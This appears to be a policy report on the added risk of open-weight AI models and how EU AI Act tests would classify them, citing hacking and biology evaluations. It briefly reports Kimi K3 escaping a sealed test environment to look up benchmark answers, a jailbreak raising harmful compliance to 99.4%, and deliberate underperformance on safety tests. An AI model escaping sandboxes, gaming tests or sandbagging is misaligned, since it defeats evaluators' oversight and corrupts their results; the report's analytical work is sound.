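When Firefox's developers fix a security hole, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the correction to work out the original flaw, then attack users who don't have the update yet. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would require only one click from the victim.

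Skilled people could already do this by hand, so GLM-5.3 mostly makes it cheaper and lets more people try. Some of the added risk may be temporary, because browser makers can shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it. Epoch AI published the study.

It is less clear how much of this leads to real attacks. In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious software flaws that some people called it "Black October". This prompted Lambert (2026) to reconsider the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a count of flaws doesn't distinguish those found with open models from those found with closed ones.

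### Kimi K3 looked level with the best

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, open models seemed to have almost caught up with closed ones. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on people's votes on models' answers, and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Reuters reported that Moonshot described K3 as approaching Anthropic's Fable.

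K3 was much further behind at hacking. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the launch. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot did not make the weights available until the following Monday, four days after the results came out.

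ExploitBench, one of UK AISI and CAISI's tests, has a model build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

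The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two most reliable |

K3's single success matters because the four publicly released models that had completed this attack before were all closed. But one success in ten tries is consistent with a true rate as low as 1% or as high as 40%. The network also had no defenders and a deliberately built route for the attacker, and the model started inside it.

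K3 therefore added hacking ability compared with the open models people already had, but much less than its ranking for everyday answers suggested. However, Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the tests, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so K3 was compared with more hacking ability than the public can get from those models.

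The security firm Irregular reached a similar result on its own copy of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had tested to solve any task in a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models started solving tasks in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. The firm names no outside funder for the work.

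Irregular also puts the number of weights K3 uses per token at 104 billion. At that size, K3 would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training.

Testers also have to watch for cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from a sealed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Looking up answers can inflate a score, and the escape is also worrying in itself.

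Earlier open releases made a less clear difference to hacking. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on one hacking benchmark (50.5% to 42.2%) and lower on another (40.0% to 49.5%). A regulator could have concluded that K2 Thinking added risk or that it didn't, depending on the benchmark. It also had few users. In its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face less than a twentieth as often as they had gpt-oss in that model's first month.

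### How many months behind?

By most estimates, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Testers measure this gap by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated network attack, which requires much longer planning, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found open models lagging by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so they seemed to be catching up.

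CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model about four months behind at hacking, and about six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer Epoch AI figure, based on GLM-5.3. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap is growing again, because Epoch AI combines different tests.

How far a model appears to lag can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On DeepSeek's own list of benchmarks, its V4 Pro is about two months behind the best US models, while CAISI found a lag of about eight. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of them are not public, so developers couldn't easily train on the answers. CAISI is a US government body judging a Chinese rival, which is a reason for some suspicion. But Britain's AISI found that V4 Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven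 behind on the network attack, so CAISI's figure is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's.

| Open model | Tester | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 |

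A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. CAISI estimates that with a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability, a, and the task's difficulty, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

It then converts ability into points, where 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. On this scale, eight months made a big difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

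### Why the lag matters

Once an open model matches a closed one, attackers no longer have to get around the closed model developer's controls. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

A shorter lag behind closed models makes an open-weight release riskier. The release gives more new capabilities to people who couldn't get past the closed models' controls, and defenders have had less time to prepare.

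How long the added risk lasts depends mostly on the next open release. Suppose a model makes 10 more attacks a month succeed, and a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later anyway. The first release then adds about 30 attacks. If the rival had needed a year, it would have added 120. (These figures are invented.)

By this reasoning, each leading release in the summer of 2026 added risk for only a short time. K3 could be downloaded about six weeks after GLM-5.2 and was better at hacking. Together, though, the releases still make dangerous abilities publicly available sooner.

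Even if open-weight models stay equally far behind the best closed models, they become more dangerous as the closed models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than the one K3 attacked and no planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which K3 had tied in Arena's ranking, failed every time.

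If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could match that result by about the middle of 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards.

### OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and trained it further on biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best methods. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

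The team then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
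| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | Lower | Level, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The altered model did better than human experts on the written answers but worse at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

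Extra training hardly helped with hacking. It raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed level with or below o3. All the models failed in the simulated networks unless they got hints. Wallace and colleagues thought the model's main problems were general ones, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

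OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't significantly advance them. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

OpenAI ran and paid for most of this work, and it wanted to release the model. However, it didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it underestimated what attackers could already get from them. This makes the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it should.

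Other flaws could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it didn't try to restore the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined group might have got more capability out of the model.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

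Retrying has become much cheaper since then. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $0.28 a task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

### Biology since gpt-oss

The government evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't show how much these models would help someone make a biological weapon. K3's evaluation covered only hacking, and the science questions in V4 Pro's were general. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

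Open models appear to be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, it scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The science test can't separate the best models well because scores are so high, and most of its questions have nothing to do with weapons. Still, open models may be less far behind in biology than in hacking.

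This matters because the best closed models have become much more capable. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology before it released gpt-oss. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. An open model a few months behind the best closed ones could be much more useful to an attacker than gpt-oss was.

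A model that answers questions well may still not help an amateur do the lab work. Measuring whether it does would take a controlled trial with novices, which neither OpenAI's study nor the government evaluations included. OpenAI's definition of High depends on whether a model helps novices, but OpenAI's tests mostly used harmless questions as stand-ins for the difficult steps.

Most novices could not have carried out the harmful training of gpt-oss either, because Wallace and colleagues needed specialist knowledge to assemble some of the biology data. However, a novice could still use an altered copy that an expert had posted.

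The biological risk added by the 2026 releases is therefore unknown, and the reassuring result for gpt-oss does not cover them. A few months of warning also helps less in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

### Does removing dangerous data work?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Constantin reports that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't be more capable of them than models people could already download.

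| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a small effect. Without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 points over K3, and they removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot ran the test in-house, but a company that wanted to look responsible would hardly have published such a small effect if it had a bigger one to show.

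Whether K3.1 Pro added risk depends on the baseline. It scores far higher than K3, but DeepSeek's open model scores higher still, so K3.1 Pro adds nothing beyond DeepSeek's model on this test.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot presumably removed examples of attacks only from that later training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights. Much of hacking is also ordinary programming and persistence, which Moonshot was trying to improve, and removing examples of attacks can't do much to limit the hacking ability that comes from those skills.

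An outside test examined K3.1 Pro's refusals, a separate safeguard. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. The refusals therefore offer little protection against misuse of the hacking ability that the cuts left in place.

A good test of the cuts would be to give both versions of K3.1 Pro the same extra training in hacking and see whether the difference between them disappears. If it did, the cuts would protect only against people who use the model unmodified.

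OpenAI had a similarly modest result when it roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals to make the comparison fair. The two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no visible effect.

This is compatible with the more encouraging finding by AISI and its research partners that filtering training data resists harmful retraining much better than defences added afterwards. A model trained on half of a large biology collection may still learn most of what it would from the whole, while a model that was never trained on the dangerous parts has more to learn before it can help anyone cause harm. Filtering is likely to work best where the danger comes from specialised facts, as it often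 does in biology, and worst where it comes from general skill. A regulator should give credit for filtering only after testing the finished model.

### Fraud and fake sexual images

The tests of gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't measure how much money a criminal could steal with them. Open models' lag behind closed ones probably matters less for fraud than for hacking. A persuasive email to an accounts department looks like ordinary business writing, so a closed model will often write one instead of refusing, and older open models write well enough too. A new open model could still add risk by making large campaigns cheaper or by letting criminals run them out of sight of a provider that would have closed their account. A phishing drill could measure some of this added risk fairly easily.

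Fake sexual images of real people are an older problem, and Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added considerable risk in this area. The hacking and biology tests don't measure that risk, and neither does the number of months that open language models trail closed ones. Closed image generators can block requests for such images, but anyone can run an open one at home, so the relevant comparison is with what a person could do without any open image model.

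By that comparison, the added risk is large and lasts as long as people keep copies. A new open image generator might add very little risk compared with those already available, even if it can do the same harm.

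## How would the three tests sort the same models, and can they be combined?

Of six well-known models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Swiss model Apertus 70B would probably keep the relief under all three tests. Whether the other four keep it depends on the test or on unpublished facts. The EU could combine the tests, but the most useful combinations would require amending the AI Act. The Act already has two procedures for considering factors other than compute, but neither measures marginal risk.

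### Six models

The table applies each test separately. A model gets the relief under the licence test if its licence meets the Commission's guidelines, and under the compute test if its training took no more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the marginal-risk test, it gets the relief unless it added substantial risk beyond that already posed by the open models available on its release date.

| Model | Licence test | Compute test | Marginal-risk test |
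|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No relief | No relief | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Uncertain for the original licence; relief for V3.2 | Relief | Uncertain |
| gpt-oss-120b | Relief | Relief | Probably relief: at most a small rise in biology |
| Apertus 70B | Almost certainly relief | Relief | Almost certainly relief: about as able as an older open model |
| Kimi K3 | No relief | Uncertain: amount of training data undisclosed | Probably no relief: better at hacking than earlier open models |
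| ESM3 (smallest version) | Probably no relief | Relief | Uncertain: plausible risk, no experiments |

The ESM3 row is hypothetical. The Commission's guidelines don't treat a protein model as general-purpose, so its developer has no duties to be relieved of. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* describes the smallest version as free for academic and research purposes, which suggests that the Commission would reject its licence.

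The marginal-risk column has no firm answers. Anyone can read a licence, and a developer knows its own compute, but a marginal-risk result exists only if somebody has run suitable tests on the relevant models. OpenAI ran such tests for gpt-oss, and the British and American governments ran them for Kimi K3's hacking ability.

### Why the tests disagree

The compute test separates Llama 3.1 405B from DeepSeek-V3, and a marginal-risk test could sort them the same way for a different reason. Only Llama is above the compute threshold, although DeepSeek-V3 was at least as capable, which makes this look like the compute test's worst mistake. Under a marginal-risk test, the order of release could separate them. Llama came out first and may have raised the level of ability that anyone could download, while DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, would be compared with a baseline that already included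 Llama. If the regulator instead compared both models with the tools available in 2023, the two would probably get the same result as each other.

Kimi K3 fails both the licence test and the marginal-risk test, but this is a coincidence, since its terms for resellers have nothing to do with its hacking ability.

Marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. If Moonshot had released K3 after DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did far better on Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 would have added nothing on that test, though its licence and training compute would have been the same.

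The tests also need different definitions of a model. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats all versions a provider builds from the same large training run as one model. This makes sense for counting compute, because a provider could otherwise split its training into several "models" that each stay below the threshold. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so its compute adds to K3's total and may push that total past the 10^25 threshold.

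The definition works badly for the other two tests. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 count as one model, although their licences differ. K3 and K3.1 Pro also count as one model, although K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks, so a marginal-risk test would have to be applied to each release separately.

The same definition can delay compliance. DeepSeek-V3 was on the market before August 2025, so V3.2 probably shares V3's grace period until August 2027, even though V3.2 came out much later.

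### Arguing a model out of the top class

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can use Article 52(2) to argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's guidelines explain how a provider can contest the presumption. The usual argument is that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and must do more than raise a reasonable doubt, because the Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

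The Commission strongly advises the provider to back up its benchmark scores with details of the model's size, architecture, data and training methods. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file.

If the provider wins, its risk duties end when the Commission informs it of the decision. It should also get the open-source relief back if its licence qualifies, since only systemic-risk status had removed that relief. But it has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

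Safeguards generally don't exempt a developer from the duties that come with systemic risk. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses and plans to add filters to its hosted version, the Commission says the model still poses a systemic risk, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty to test its safeguards by promising to add them.

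Filtering the training data is harder to classify, because a model that never learned how to make a virus arguably lacks the ability, while one that refuses to explain it has the ability under some control. The guidelines list data curation among the information a provider should submit, but don't say whether filtering counts as a mitigation. Moonshot's data cuts had little effect on K3.1 Pro, so the Commission would be right to look at test results and ignore the description of the filtering.

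### A moving standard

Because "most advanced" is not a fixed level, a provider can lose this argument one year and win it later for the same model. Meta would have struggled to argue in July 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B was far from the frontier. If it makes the argument about the same weights in 2027, when its grace period ends, it should win easily.

The Commission makes the comparison as of the time of notification. Since a provider may have to notify before training starts, the Commission could compare the forecast abilities of a model that will be finished in six months with today's best models. That would make the new model look more advanced than it will be when it comes out. The Commission says it may take later information into account, which would largely solve the problem.

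A moving standard keeps the top class small, but it also lets dangerous models drop out of it. A model that can help an amateur make a virus is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

### Why this isn't a marginal-risk test

Under Article 52(2), the provider compares its model with the best models in the world, including closed ones. A marginal-risk test would measure only the risk the model adds, whatever its rank, so a model can do well in one comparison and badly in the other.

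Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models on browser attacks. Moonshot could use this result to argue under Article 52(2) that K3 isn't among the most advanced models, though it would struggle to win that argument on general ability. The same result would count against Moonshot in a marginal-risk test, because K3, which anyone can download, still beat the strongest earlier open-weight model.

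Conversely, if two companies release equally capable, record-breaking open models a month apart, both belong in the top class, but the second may add very little risk. Its developer could argue that it presents no systemic risk because the first model already created that risk. The guidelines don't discuss this argument, and it would probably fail because the Act addresses the risks of the model itself.

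### Bringing a smaller model in

The Commission can also place a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP in the top class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The European Commission also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, how well it scales and its access to tools. The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

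*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines reach for the Commission's research centre, but the user criteria are nearly useless for open weights before release.

Capability evaluations are more promising, because the Commission could use them to designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. But it would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so this standard too would move as those models improve. Hacker and colleagues criticise Annex XIII for this moving standard.

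Timing is the biggest problem with designation. A provider below the threshold doesn't have to tell the Commission about its model, so the Commission may not learn of it until the weights are public. The provider's risk duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation.

The Commission could in theory designate a model between its launch on the developer's servers and the release of its weights. But a gap like K3's, which lasted less than two weeks, is far too short for a decision that the provider might challenge in court.

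A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

### Has anyone used these procedures?

As of December 2026, no successful rebuttal appears to be public, nor does any designation of a model below the threshold. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so outsiders should eventually be able to see which models are in the class.

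The AI Office evidently has some idea already. In August it sent providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about the risk duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU. There may also have been undisclosed disputes, since the European Commission says it prefers to start with private technical discussions with providers.

Staffing will limit how often the Commission can do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That may be enough to judge a few disputed models, but probably not dozens.

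### California and New York

Two American states also use compute, but they set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's and give no relief for an open licence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

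None of the six models in the table reaches 10^26 operations of training compute, so California imposes no duties for any of them. If Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

SB 53 contains a small element of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a library or a website as the existing source, but not a rival's model. This avoids the problem of successive releases that each add only a little risk.

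New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold for models of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered models distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million and exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

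The revenue test would suit Apertus, because a university consortium could exceed any compute threshold without taking on the heaviest duties. It would also spare a small company with a very efficient and dangerous model, so revenue is a better measure of who can afford the duties than of who should have them. The distillation clause in New York's original bill is more useful for Europe, because the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total.

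### Four ways to combine or replace the tests

The EU has roughly four options if it wants to improve on the current rules.

| Design | Who gains | Who loses | What the EU would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and publication for paperwork, compute for testing, assessed risk for heavy duties | Developers of large but unremarkable models; the public | Developers of small but dangerous models | Legislation |
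| Capability benchmarks in place of compute | Developers that need a lot of compute for ordinary results | Efficient developers | A delegated act to add benchmarks; probably legislation to drop compute |
| More relief for more openness | Businesses that build on open models | Developers that keep their data secret | Legislation |
| A lower danger threshold for open weights | Potential victims of misuse | Developers of the strongest open models | Perhaps only a delegated act |

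The Commission could use revised guidelines to support each of these designs, by explaining what counts as good evidence or setting itself a deadline. But it couldn't create any of the designs this way, because guidelines can't add a condition to Article 53(2) or remove a duty from Article 55.

### Paperwork, testing and heavy duties

The first design separates decisions that the Act currently ties together. A provider would get the paperwork relief if it released its model under a free licence and published what the waived documents would contain. Compute would determine only which models need a short set of safety tests before release. The results would determine which providers take on the full risk duties.

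Suppose, for illustration, that the EU set the testing threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Every model in the table except ESM3 would need testing. Testing Apertus would probably be quick, since it performs about as well as an older model. Kimi K3 would go on to a full assessment because of its hacking results. OpenAI would have to publish more about gpt-oss's training or write the technical file, but it probably wouldn't have to meet the full risk duties.

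The main drawback is that public projects like Apertus would have to run tests that the law doesn't currently require. The EU could reduce this burden by paying for the tests, or by accepting standard benchmark results for any model that scores no higher than an approved reference model.

A provider could game this system by deliberately making its model do badly on the safety tests, or by distilling a large model into one whose training compute is just below 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office could detect deliberate underperformance in an open-weight model fairly easily by downloading the model and training it to score as high as possible, but only after release unless the provider had to hand over the weights earlier. Preventing the use of distillation to stay below the threshold would require counting some of the large model's compute toward the smaller model's total.

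The Commission could try to get a similar result without legislation by lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 through a delegated act, then promising in its guidelines that good test results would normally be enough for a rebuttal. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives this approach some support, since under the Act the Commission "shall" update the thresholds when necessary, with algorithmic improvements mentioned as a reason.

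But this workaround would be bad for open science, because Apertus's developers would lose the paperwork relief and take on the full risk duties until the Commission accepted their arguments. If most providers were expected to succeed, the workaround would also be hard to justify under Article 52(2), which allows rebuttals "exceptionally".

### Benchmarks instead of compute

Article 51 already defines the top class by capabilities and allows the Commission to add benchmarks by delegated act. Removing compute altogether would be harder, because the presumption at 10^25 is written into the Act. The Commission can amend the threshold, but deleting it would probably exceed that power.

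Benchmarks would handle DeepSeek-V3 better than a compute threshold, since its efficient training wouldn't lower its score. But a developer can't know the score before it pays for training, while it can budget for compute in advance. Results also vary between tests meant to measure the same ability, as they did when CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss.

A legal threshold would also give developers, who normally want the highest possible scores, a reason to want low ones on the tests that count. They can't easily score low on tests of general ability, because customers look at those scores when they choose a model, but they could on a test of virus-making, where a low score wouldn't hurt sales.

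The EU could therefore use general benchmarks to decide which models to examine, and unpublished tests of dangerous abilities to decide which duties apply. It would have to replace the general benchmarks regularly as models master them.

### More relief for more openness

The EU could waive each required document only if the provider has published its contents, instead of giving every qualifying model the same relief. Releasing a model under a free licence with usage instructions would exempt the provider from most of the documentation for downstream businesses. Publishing a full account of the training process, data, compute and energy use would exempt it from the technical file as well.

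Apertus would keep its relief from both documents. gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.2 would keep only part of that relief, because their developers have published neither their training data nor a detailed enough account of it. Llama and Kimi K3 would still get no relief unless the EU also decided to reward partly open licences. Rewarding those licences would be a mistake, because the result of a yes-or-no licence test is one of the few things in this area that a developer can predict.

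The EU shouldn't turn an openness index into law either. The existing indexes rank the same companies very differently, and a provider could collect points by publishing whatever is easiest. A list of required items is harder to game, but a provider could still write a vague description and call it complete, so the AI Office would need to check some of these descriptions.

It may have to check many of them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, found that only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, had published the training summary the Act requires of all providers. If providers skip a document that is already compulsory, a more demanding publication rule won't achieve much on its own.

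The most open developers would gain nothing directly from this design, since they already have the relief. The design would mainly produce better information about other developers' models.

### A lower threshold for open weights

For the top class, the EU could also adopt Tse and colleagues' idea of a lower danger threshold for open weights. Recital 111 gives this some legal support because, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds and benchmarks "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". The Commission has also said it could introduce additional thresholds by delegated act.

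This might not survive a court challenge. A recital can help to interpret the Commission's powers but can't extend them, and the top class is still supposed to contain the most advanced models. An open-weight developer could reasonably argue that a model six months behind the frontier isn't one of them, however it was released.

Developers could also get around the rule by offering a model on their own servers first and publishing the weights later. To prevent this, the EU would have to require a separate assessment when the weights are published, even if the model hasn't changed.

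In the Digital Omnibus, the EU has already taken the method of release into account for one particular harm. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems where this is a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. If users get around the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example.

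This rule applies to AI systems rather than models, so it doesn't settle what the developer of an open image model has to do. But it directly addresses a risk that the compute threshold mostly misses, and a provider can't avoid it by choosing a different licence or training a smaller model. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and the EU adopted it in July 2026, so amending the Act can take less than eight months when governments want to do it.
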